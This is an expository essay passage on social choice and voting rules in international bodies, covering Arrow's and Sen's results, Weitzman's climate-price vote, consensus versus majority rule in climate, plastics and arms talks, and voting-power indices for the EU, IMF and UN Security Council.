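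Sen's result applies poorly to states in another respect. Some philosophers answer Sen by setting aside "meddlesome" preferences, such as a wish to control what someone else reads. This reply fails for the reactor because A's interest in B's coal smoke is not meddling. But the smoke also weakens B's claim that its power stations are a purely domestic matter. States have the strongest claim to decide alone when their choices hardly affect anyone else, and in those cases other states have little reason to hold the preferences that produce the paradox. A government's authority over its territory also needs a different defence from a person's freedom to read, since the government may use that authority against its own citizens.

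The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists several critics who object to Sen's definition of a right as power over the collective ranking. If sovereignty means only that each state chooses its own actions, the reactor case is an ordinary game with an inefficient result, like the climate model. That seems the better reading of what states claim, but it does not settle what counts as domestic. Letting each party describe the disputed matter in its own terms may not help, because the philosopher Hun Chung, whose result Mapping Ignorance summarises, proved that the conflict can persist when people conceive of the same events differently.

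### Putting the options on one line

Arrow's theorem assumes that the parties may rank the options in any order. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well if their rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options fit on one line so that each party has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Levels of a carbon price may fit this description. The options in the first example cannot be arranged this way, because each is some bloc's last choice, and a party with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one of three options last.

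With an odd number of voters, the median voter has equally many voters on either side, and that voter's favourite beats every other option. If three blocs favour carbon prices of $20, $50 and $110, then $50 beats any higher price with the votes of the first two blocs and any lower price with the votes of the last two. Choosing the median of the blocs' reported favourites is also strategy-proof. The bloc that wants $110 gains nothing by claiming to want $500, because the median is still $50, and claiming to want less than $50 would lower the result.

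Weitzman (2015), in *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, builds on this result. Countries in his imagined assembly vote on one carbon price, with votes in proportion to population, and each country keeps the revenue it collects. In his model, an extra dollar on the price reduces each person's emissions by the same amount k, so it reduces the emissions of all m people by m × k. Person i values each ton avoided anywhere at bᵢ and so gains m × k × bᵢ. The same dollar costs the person about P × k, because at a price of P the last tons given up were worth P apiece. The gain and the cost balance at

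price that person i prefers = m × bᵢ

The efficient price is m times the average of the b's, while the vote produces m times the median. A country voting on its own quota has an incentive to ask for a large one, but a country voting on a common price knows that a higher price also makes every other country cut.

The vote is a good guide only if the median is close to the average. With three blocs of equal population that favour $20, $50 and $110, the efficient price is $60 and the vote gives $50. If warming hurt the last bloc so badly that it favoured $500, the efficient price would be $190, but the vote would still give $50. In a follow-up, *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman argued that the voted price is unlikely to be far from the efficient one. His 2015 paper was more cautious and left open which would be higher.

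Voting on a worldwide cap with tradable permits does worse in the model, even if countries have already agreed to share permits equally per head. Each person's preferred cap then corresponds to a price of

m × bᵢ + (c̄ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the price at which that person's emissions would drop to zero and c̄ is its average. Heavy emitters have a high cᵢ and vote for a looser cap because they will have to buy permits. Light emitters vote for a tighter one because they will sell them. If cᵢ is $10 above average in the $20 bloc, $20 above in the $50 bloc and $30 below in the $110 bloc, the preferred prices become $10, $30 and $140. The vote now gives $30, half the efficient price.

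Weitzman assumes that enough states would submit to such a vote, which he calls "truly a heroic assumption". He suggests that enforcement might need tariffs on countries that refuse. The line is also hard to obtain, because somebody must first persuade the sellers to drop quotas from the list. And poorer countries usually ask for money as well as emission cuts, which brings cycles back. Suppose the three blocs must divide a fund of 100. For every possible division, there is another that two blocs prefer. The islands and the sellers can vote to take 50 each and leave the exporters nothing. The exporters can then offer the islands 60 and keep 40, and together they outvote the sellers. The sellers can respond by offering the exporters 55 and keeping 45, but then the islands and the sellers would both do better under the original split.

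### Strength of preference and shorter lists

Rankings leave out how much each party cares, and that information can break a cycle. Suppose the three options in the opening example are worth these amounts, in billions of dollars a year:

| | Price | Quotas | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Sellers | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Exporters | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 7 |

The price has the highest total. Arrow excluded such sums because he thought that one person's satisfaction could not meaningfully be added to another's. Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each party prefers an option is not enough to escape the theorem unless the measurements are also comparable between parties. Money provides a common scale, but a dollar means more to a poor country than to a rich one, so the totals favour rich countries. The parties can also exaggerate. If the sellers double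 their figures, quotas win by 16 to 12. A later section covers schemes that make parties pay for influence, which are meant to keep such reports honest.

Grading options requires less information than putting dollar figures on them. Each party could grade every option from excellent to terrible, and the group could rank the options by their median grade. This method meets Arrow's conditions when they are applied to grades instead of rankings, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that voting with grades lay outside his theorem. But grades help only if they mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and governments have not agreed even on what counts as an "ambitious" climate target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow, a similar impossibility result holds if parties may have very different grading standards.

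Another way out is to offer only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that accepts all votes, counts voters equally, treats the two options equally, and responds positively when voters switch sides, so that a single switch breaks a tie. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. The difficulty is then choosing which two options to offer. In the opening example, a vote between quotas and no agreement produces quotas, while a vote between the price and no agreement produces no agreement. Whoever drafts the ballot therefore has the same power as the chair.

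Asking for less than a full ranking helps little. In 1969 Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but allowed ties to be inconsistent, so that the group could be indifferent between the price and quotas and between quotas and no agreement, yet still prefer the price to no agreement. He found that every such rule gives a veto to each member of some group of parties. If that group includes everyone, the rule resembles the unanimity that states often practise.

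### Do real votes cycle?

The political scientist William Riker thought these problems discredited the idea of a popular will. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that when majorities cycle, the result reflects the order of voting and the skill of politicians. His evidence came largely from American history. In 1846 the House of Representatives debated a bill to fund a peace with Mexico, and some members wanted to ban slavery in any territory gained. Riker estimated how each faction ranked the bill with the ban, the bill without it and no bill at all, and concluded that majority preferences among the three formed a cycle.

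The economist Gordon Tullock had already argued in 1967 that Arrow's theorem mattered little in practice. He reasoned that if there are many voters and their favourite policies are spread fairly evenly around a centre, cycles arise mainly among options near the centre that differ only slightly. The outcome of majority voting might then shift a little, but it would not be one that most people find extreme. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examined Riker's historical cases and others, and concluded that nearly all of them rest on mistaken guesses about how voters ranked options.

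The guesses are hard to avoid, because a roll call records only the pairs that came to a vote. Mackie is right that this makes a claimed cycle weak evidence, but it also means a real cycle could go unrecorded if the chair never called the vote that would have revealed it.

If all rankings of three options are equally likely, majority voting among three voters produces a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%, and the chance rises with more voters or more options. Real rankings are not equally likely, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Discussion may also make cycles rarer, since results from experiments with deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue before answering, are consistent with the idea that discussion moves people toward single-peaked preferences.

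Tullock's argument is less reassuring for states than for electorates. His voters were many and spread around a centre, whereas states often negotiate as a few large blocs with money at stake, as in the division of the fund. States are also better placed to vote strategically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that manipulation takes detailed information about others' preferences and can be very hard to compute. Ordinary voters lack the information and the time, but diplomats spend months learning one another's positions. Some strategic voting is harmless, though, as when the islands vote for quotas because they prefer that compromise to having no agreement.

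Recent votes on shipping show what the record can and cannot settle. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for draft rules that would charge ships for emissions above a limit. In October they met to adopt the rules but instead voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote. *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) attributes the delay to a suggestion by the agency's secretariat and adds that many countries that had not declared a position voted for it.

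Nobody could show that this was a cycle. The United States had threatened supporters of the rules with tariffs and sanctions, so some governments' preferences may have changed between the two votes. Governments also never voted between adoption and rejection in October, so we don't know which would have won. But the motion to delay gave hesitant governments a third option, and it won.

In December 2026 the members put off the decision again, until October 2027. Saudi Arabia has proposed an alternative that would let shipowners invest directly in emission cuts, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Arab News reports in *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* that countries would have to approve any alternative text in April before it could replace the original in October. The April meeting will therefore largely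 determine the options available in October.

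## Unanimity or majority when nobody can enforce the result

Members of the shipping agency could vote on their dispute over ship emissions, but parties to the UN climate convention can vote on very little because they have disagreed since 1995 about how large a majority a decision should need. Talks on plastics and on weapons are stuck in similar ways. Many international bodies let any state block a decision, and states sometimes have good reason to do this when nobody can enforce the result, even though it looks wasteful.

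Under *unanimity*, a decision needs the vote of every party. A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes, and a *qualified majority* is a larger share, often two-thirds or three-quarters. Under a *consensus rule*, there is no vote, and a decision passes unless a party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can stay silent and let it pass.

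In practice, the chair decides whether an objection is enough to block consensus, and chairs have decided differently. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, recounts how six countries' opposition kept the 2009 Copenhagen Accord from formal adoption. A year later in Cancún, the chair overruled Bolivia, declaring that "consensus does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the chair pushed through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol and ignored Russia's request to speak. Russia retaliated the following year. According to Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, Russia blocked the agenda of one of the convention's subsidiary bodies, stopping its work for two weeks.

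### The older case for unanimity

The economist Knut Wicksell made the case for unanimity in 1896, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose a plan gives four countries a gain of 1 each and a fifth country a loss of 10. A majority would pass it, although it does more harm than good. Under unanimity, only plans that leave every party at least as well off can pass.

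Unanimity also stops some good plans. If four countries each gain 5 from a plan and the fifth loses 2, the four have to pay the fifth at least 2 for its vote, and the fifth can hold out for almost all of their combined gain of 20. Buchanan and Tullock therefore argued that raising the required share of votes has two opposing effects. Each party is less likely to be outvoted on something that hurts it, but bargaining takes longer and holding out becomes more profitable. For many decisions, the combined loss from being outvoted and from bargaining is smallest at some share short of unanimity.

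Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule countries would choose before they know what decisions will come up. A country in that position would accept losing some votes if it expected to gain overall. They show that some majority rule is almost always best if someone can make the losers comply. They argue that NATO and the World Trade Organization use unanimity because they have no way to do this.

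### When a majority rule enforces itself

In the model, N countries face a new proposal in each round. Each country gets a benefit B if all of them carry it out, and nothing otherwise. A customs union works roughly like this, since a higher common tariff achieves little if goods can still enter through a member that kept the old one. Carrying out the proposal costs a country either θL or θH, where θL < B < θH, so low-cost countries favour it and high-cost countries oppose it. Only the country itself knows its cost.

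If V countries are in favour, going ahead adds V × (B − θL) − (N − V) × (θH − B) to the total payoff. This is positive or zero when V is at least

(θH − B) / (θH − θL) × N

and the best quota, q\*, is this number rounded up. It is high when losing a vote hurts a lot and winning one helps only a little.

Suppose there are five countries, B = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.8, and each country is in favour with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A country in favour gains 0.5 from a proposal and a country against it loses 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 / 1.3 × 5, or about 3.08, so the best quota is 4 votes.

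| Countries in favour | Chance | Total gain from going ahead | Gain per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 36% | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 31% | −0.1 | −0.02 |

With a quota of 4, a country can expect about 0.17 per round (0.17 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.24). Under unanimity it can expect only the first term, about 0.08.

If five countries meet only once and have no enforcer, a country that loses the vote is better off ignoring the result. The best they can do is vote honestly and go ahead only when all five are in favour. Under this rule, no country has a reason to lie or break its word, so unanimity requires coordination but no enforcement.

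If they meet repeatedly, the countries can agree that a single refusal will end their cooperation for good. An outvoted country then saves θH − B by refusing, but it gives up U(q), its expected payoff per round under quota q, in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later rounds are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ) times U(q) today. A majority rule is therefore self-enforcing if

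θH − B ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U(q)

In the example, the left side is 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right side is 9 × 0.17, or about 1.5, so the quota of 4 holds. With a discount factor of 0.8, the right side is 4 × 0.17, or about 0.7, so the quota fails. The critical discount factor is about 0.82.

When countries are too impatient to sustain the best quota, q\*, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, because any quota in between requires even more patience. With ten countries and the same costs and probabilities, q\* is 7 and needs a discount factor of at least 0.85, while a quota of 8 needs 0.87 and a quota of 9 needs 0.93. An outvoted country saves 0.8 by refusing, whatever the quota, but a higher quota lets fewer good proposals through, so the country has less to lose. Under unanimity this temptation disappears because nobody is ever outvoted, but ten such countries would all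 agree less than 3% of the time.

The threat to end all cooperation is not very believable, because carrying it out would hurt every country and they would be tempted to start cooperating again. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offending country instead, which would leave it just as badly off but hurt the others much less.

### What makes a majority rule easier to keep

Countries with similar interests can sustain a majority rule at lower discount factors. Suppose that in half of the rounds all five countries have the same cost, which is still low with a probability of 0.7. The quota of 4 is now worth 0.26 per round and can be sustained at discount factors of about 0.75 or higher. An outvoted country complies because of what it would lose by leaving, and it loses more when the members agree more often. Countries that usually agree also lose little by requiring unanimity, which is worth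 0.22 here.

Payments to the losers also help. If each of four winners pays 0.1 to the one country they outvoted, that country's loss from complying falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the critical discount factor falls from 0.82 to 0.70. But nobody can force the winners to pay, and if the payments are too generous, countries will vote against proposals they like in order to collect. When the discount factor is low enough, unanimity is still the best rule.

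Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the proposals are sensitive, with costs of 0.2 or 2.6, so that an outvoted country loses 1.6. If the discount factor is between about 0.84 and 0.88, the best arrangement is a quota of 4 for ordinary proposals and unanimity for sensitive ones. The European Union similarly decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members.

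The discount factor also depends on how often a body makes decisions, because it is the weight a government gives to the next decision. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.95 gives a decision five years away a weight of only 0.77.

Maggi and Morelli also predict that an organisation that can turn candidates away may move from unanimity to majority voting but never back, because it never becomes less valuable to its members as more countries apply. The EU switched to majority voting in several policy areas, and the International Standards Organization did so in the 1970s.

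Macé and Treibich (2023), in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, find a different advantage of unanimity, which exists even if the losers must comply. In their example, three members vote repeatedly on two types of proposal. Type A gives the members payoffs of 5, 1 and −3, and type B gives them 5, −1 and −1. Chance decides who gets which payoff, so all three would gain in the long run if every proposal passed.

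To achieve this, members must sometimes vote for proposals that hurt them, and the threat of a return to selfish voting keeps them doing so. Selfish voting passes nothing under unanimity but still passes type A proposals under simple majority, so the threat is weaker under simple majority. If 80% of proposals are type A, members with discount factors between 0.75 and 0.83 can pass everything under unanimity but not under simple majority. The same mechanism may explain why many committees with majority rules rarely record a dissenting vote. Patient members support proposals they dislike because they expect the same in return.

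### Four deadlocks

The climate convention's draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds majority to decide once all efforts to reach consensus had failed, which was ordinary for a UN treaty. Before the first conference of the parties, in Berlin in 1995, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait began to insist on consensus for all substantive decisions. Depledge reports that American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them, sometimes by passing notes during meetings. The United States and France also wanted consensus, but only for decisions about money, which developing countries wanted to put to a vote. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they still decide by consensus, though they apply the rest of the draft rules at every conference.

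At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, the parties adopted neither of the two main political texts, despite almost 50 hours of overtime (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). The final draft did not mention fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, lists the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and three small states among the countries that rejected it. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries were the main opponents of any text calling for a phase-out of fossil fuels.

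Critics usually blame consensus for giving power to the least willing party, and Kemp cites political scientists who call this the "Law of the Least Ambitious Program". In Antalya, however, countries that wanted a stronger text also used the veto. A two-thirds rule might not have helped them. If about 195 countries had voted, about 65 could have blocked a text. Vasilopoulos names 33 objectors on one side, counting the EU's 27 members separately, and 23 on the other. The weak text might have passed over European objections, or a stronger one over Russian and Arab objections, depending on how the remaining countries voted and who chose the text.

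Countries in the plastics treaty talks have disputed the voting rules almost from the start. UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) provides for a two-thirds vote as a last resort. At the Paris session in 2023, Saudi Arabia challenged this provision with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China. According to Dialogue Earth, the argument took up two of the session's five days. The committee kept the rule in provisional use but adopted a statement that members would "recall this lack of agreement" if anyone invoked it. Nobody has, and a session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

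In February 2026, after hours without agreement, the plastics treaty committee elected the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano as chair in the second round of a ballot, according to Eurocom's *Чилийски дипломат поема преговорите за глобален договор срещу пластмасовото замърсяване* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on AFP reporting. A vote on the treaty itself would be harder to win. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report. If all 184 countries in the talks voted, a two-thirds majority would be 123. A hundred votes would be enough only if no more than 50 countries voted against. The next round is in Nairobi in March 2027.

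Arms control has some of the highest stakes, so the model would predict unanimity there, and states do use consensus. In May 2026, a four-week conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, became the third in a row to end without an agreed text. AP reported that the United States and Iran had clashed since the opening and that the chair did not say who had blocked consensus. Russia blocked it at the previous review, in 2022, over its invasion of Ukraine and references to the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The reviews normally take place every five years, and by the model's logic such long gaps make a majority rule even harder to sustain.

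Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, ended a little better in November 2026. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, adds that more than 100 states asked for new law and that Russia led the opposition. States have bypassed this forum before, most notably with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

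Maggi and Morelli extend their model to such coalitions of the willing, where a proposal can work without everyone. If the discount factor is too low for outvoted countries to comply, the best outcome is for the countries in favour to go ahead alone, provided there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. Maggi and Morelli assume that outsiders get none of the benefit. This fits their example of the euro, which Britain stayed out of, better than it fits the climate. In Antalya, more than 90 countries signed an electrification pledge, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. But a stable climate is a non-excludable public good, so even supporters of the pledge are tempted to leave the work to others.

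### The possibility of a vote

Supporters of voting do not expect votes to be held often. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Dialogue Earth that the possibility of a vote is enough to make countries negotiate in good faith, because "nobody wants to find themselves on the losing end of ...".

Suppose an oil exporter would lose 8 under the text that most countries want, 3 under a compromise, and nothing if the talks fail. Under consensus, it blocks both texts. If the others can outvote it, it has to choose between losing 8 and losing 3, so it accepts the compromise.

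Kemp cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects. Both allow majority votes, but at the time he wrote they had made every decision by consensus. He also cites a large sample of international institutions in which 79% practised consensus although only 47% had it in their rules. These findings are weak evidence that the threat of a vote produces agreement. If Maggi and Morelli are right, countries are more likely to adopt majority rules where they already tend to agree, so they would reach consensus easily anyway.

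Some of the people Kemp interviewed raised a more basic objection, that an outvoted country might not comply. The oil exporter in the example loses 8 only if it carries out the text. If it can ignore the text without consequences, the threat of a vote gives it no reason to compromise. Kemp replies that the convention could make access to carbon markets or climate finance depend on compliance. This might move a poor country that needs the money, but it would have little effect on Saudi Arabia. He also argues that a stronger agreement among the rest could be worth losing a few members.

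A vote can adopt the text of a plastics treaty, but each country still decides for itself whether to ratify it. A majority could therefore adopt a treaty that the main plastic producers never join. Whether that is better than a weak treaty that every country joins depends on how much the members could achieve without those producers.

Replacing a consensus rule is itself difficult. The climate convention requires parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any country that wants to keep its veto can block the change. The conference presidency held consultations in 1996 that produced a list of alternatives, including a seven-eighths majority, but no agreement followed. A UNFCCC paper calculated that a seven-eighths majority would have required 150 votes if all 171 parties at the time took part. Twenty-two countries together could therefore still have blocked a decision.

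In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried another route. They proposed amending the convention itself to introduce voting, which three-quarters of the parties can do. But each government would have had to ratify the amendment, so the convention might have ended up with different decision rules for different members. The proposal never won enough support, and parties have not discussed it since 2018. Kemp expected that only a crisis would bring a change, and it is unclear whether the failure in Antalya will be enough of one.

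### Countries that know which side they will be on

Maggi and Morelli assume that countries choose the voting rule without knowing which side they will be on. They defend this assumption for cases where future issues are hard to predict, and concede that it fails where present differences between countries predict future ones well.

The climate talks are such a case. In 1995, Saudi Arabia already knew it would oppose cutting oil use, and the rich countries knew they would pay into any fund. Each group demanded a veto where it expected to be outvoted. The plastics talks divide along much the same lines, and many of the countries that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons are developing such weapons.

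Suppose one country in the five-country example opposes every proposal, while each of the others still favours a proposal with probability 0.7. With a quota of 4, a proposal passes only when the other four all favour it, which happens 24% of the time. The permanent opponent loses 0.8 each time, or about 0.19 per round on average. It loses nothing under unanimity, so it will never agree to a quota of 4. It would not comply with the result either, however patient it is, because it expects no future gains to make up for its losses.

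The other four each gain about 0.12 per round, or 0.48 in total, which is more than the opponent loses. They could buy its agreement for 0.19 and still come out ahead. But each of the four would have to keep paying every round, with no court to enforce payment, and the opponent would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

The model predicts consensus when enforcement is weak, but the climate convention's use of consensus is weak support for it, because the oil exporters would have demanded consensus however well the others could enforce a vote. The model's prediction about size fits the evidence less well. Under fairly mild assumptions, it predicts that bodies using unanimity will be smaller than those using majority rule, yet the climate convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each have more than 190 parties. These treaties deal with worldwide problems and try to include every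 country, whereas the members in the model admit only as many countries as suits them.

The EU fits the model better. It makes hundreds of decisions a year, so a country that loses one vote can expect to win others soon, and it has money to compensate losers. It also has a court, which the model leaves out, so its success with majority voting does not show that repeated dealings alone would be enough to sustain it.

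Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some countries have less to lose than others from a breakdown of cooperation, the best rule for intermediate discount factors would probably give a veto only to those countries, because they are the hardest to punish.

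## How many votes each party should have: weights, vetoes and double majorities

Maggi and Morelli's model gives every country one vote. In the European Union, that would give Malta, with 0.57 million people, as many votes as Germany, with 83.5 million (populations for 2026 votes, from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427*, 2025). Many international bodies therefore give some members more votes than others, or a veto. A member's *voting weight* is the number of votes it casts, and its *voting power* is the chance that its vote changes the result. The two can differ greatly.

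### Luxembourg's vote

The best-known example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

The *Banzhaf index* measures a member's power by counting the combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which its own vote decides the result. With five other members, there are 32 combinations. Luxembourg's vote matters only if the others' yes votes add up to exactly 11, which is impossible because the others have 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, all even numbers. Belgium's vote matters when the others' yes votes add up to 10 or 11. This happens in 6 combinations, when exactly two of the three large countries and the Netherlands vote yes, with or without Luxembourg.

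| | Votes | Share of all votes | Decisive combinations, out of 32 | Share of all decisive combinations | Decisive combinations if the quota were 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 8 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 4 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 4 |

If the quota had been 13, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium despite having half as many votes. Negotiators therefore cannot judge a set of weights without knowing the quota.

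Luxembourg had more power in practice. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), its vote was worthless only on proposals from the European Commission. Other weighted votes also needed the support of four of the six countries, so Luxembourg could decide the result when the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against. The three small countries also worked closely together. If they had chosen a common position by majority and cast their 5 votes as one, Luxembourg would have been decisive 19% of the time, the same as Belgium. The basic index excludes the effect of this cooperation because it treats members' votes as independent.

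### The square root of the population

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised the index in 1946, almost 20 years before the lawyer John Banzhaf. Penrose wanted every citizen to have equal influence, whatever the size of their country. A citizen's influence is the chance that they decide their country's position, multiplied by the chance that the country decides the result.

A citizen decides the country's position only if all the others split evenly. If n citizens each vote yes or no at random, the chance of this is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.08% in a country of a million and 0.008% in a country of 100 million. The chance is ten times smaller in the larger country, so that country needs ten times the power to give each citizen the same influence. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. Germany has 123 times as many people as Luxembourg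 and would get 11 times the power.

The law assumes that there are only two options and that citizens vote independently, each as likely to vote yes as no. The second assumption is weak because compatriots often think alike. If each citizen had a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of an even split among a million would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. More realistically, a population might lean one way on some issues and the other way on others. If the yes share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the chance of an even split among n citizens is about 1/n, and power should be proportional to population. The choice between the two formulas therefore depends on how much compatriots' opinions vary together, which opinion polls can measure.

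The assumption of two options leaves out the power to draft the text, which can matter more than votes.

### Weights based on what is at stake

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the voting weights that maximize the total benefit to all citizens. When a country votes yes, some of its citizens gain and others lose. Its weight should equal their expected net gain, given only how the country voted. If 62% of its people are in favour and 38% against, and all care equally, the net gain is 24% of the population.

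In their example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen is independently equally likely to be for or against a decision, and gets 1 if it goes their way and −1 if it does not. Weights proportional to population would let the third country decide everything. But its citizens all agree only a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so their expected net gain when their majority gets its way is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Weighting each country by this expected gain gives weights of 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, and the total expected benefit rises from 1.5 to 1.75.

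If citizens think independently, this method gives large countries weights proportional to the square root of population, as Penrose proposed. If every country consists of the same number of like-minded blocs, such as farmers or union members, it gives weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson compared both versions with EU proposals and found that the weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 closely matched a model in which each bloc has a million people, while a draft constitution of 2003 used weights proportional to population.

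The threshold follows the same logic as Maggi and Morelli's best quota. If countries that oppose a change typically lose γ times as much as its supporters gain, the threshold should be γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. By this formula, an 85% threshold makes sense only if opponents lose almost six times as much as supporters gain.

The main objection, from Arrow, is that there is no agreed way to compare how much different people care. Barberà and Jackson avoid the problem in their EU calculations by counting every citizen's preference equally, but then an islander about to lose their home counts no more than someone mildly annoyed by a fuel tax. The method can also leave small countries with no influence. If countries have 1, 1 and 7 blocs of equal size, the best weights are 1, 1 and about 2.2, so the largest country decides alone and the other two have little reason to join. The method would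 also give a large dictatorship less weight than a smaller democracy if the dictator's vote were unrelated to what the people wanted, and no dictator would sign a treaty that did this.

### Four schemes in use

In *Voting rules in international organizations*, the law professor Posner calls the variety of existing rules "bewildering". The four rules below protect large or wealthy members in different ways.

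| Body | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member voting against | Any of the 5 permanent members |
| International Monetary Fund, major decisions | 85% of weighted votes | The United States |
| Council of the EU, most laws | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, tighter controls | Two-thirds of votes, with a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Nobody |

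If all 15 members of the Security Council voted yes or no at random, a resolution would pass 2.6% of the time, and a permanent member would be decisive ten times as often as an elected one. If it took two permanent members to block a resolution, 12.3% would pass. *Reform of the United Nations Security Council* (Gould and Rablen, 2017) assessed 11 reform proposals for fairness and efficiency, and only one, a weaker veto, stood out. But weakening the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

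The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each of its IMF members, 191 in all, has a quota that sets how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. Major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has 16.5% of the votes in the IMF's table, so the other 190 members cannot reach 85% without it. (The Congressional Research Service's figure of 17.43% is the American share of quotas. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which makes the American share of votes slightly smaller.)

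In 2023 the IMF approved a 50% increase in quotas, which was still awaiting approval by the US Congress in April 2026 (Reuters, *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower*, 2026). In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to get approval and wanted a new formula for any later redistribution (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). Redistributing quotas also takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any change that would remove its veto.

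The EU's *double majority* counts both states and people. Ministers adopt about 80% of EU laws this way, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. By the 2026 figures, the five largest states have 66% of the population and could pass laws by themselves if only population counted. If only states counted, the 15 smallest could do so with 14% of the population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it, so Germany, France and Italy need a fourth even though they have 47% of the population. Abstaining counts as voting against.

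Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, calculate that 13.2% of all possible combinations of states can pass a law. They measure each state's power with the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which is its chance of completing a majority when members join a coalition in random order. Luxembourg now has 0.85% of the power and 0.14% of the population. A Franco-German working group proposed lowering the population threshold to 60% and raising the states threshold to 60%, or 17 states, which would cut the share of winning combinations to 8.4%. Requiring 14 states and 61% of the population would raise the share to 20.8%, and no country would lose more than 2% of its present power.

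The Montreal Protocol uses a simpler double majority to tighten its controls on ozone-depleting substances. Under Article 2, the parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. If 150 developing countries and 45 others vote, the developing countries have more than the 130 votes needed, but they still need 23 of the 45. The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances, which protected the largest users.

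The new limits bind even the parties that voted against them, without further ratification. A party that objects can leave, but it then faces the protocol's trade ban. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which each party must ratify for itself.

### Why countries without a vote might comply

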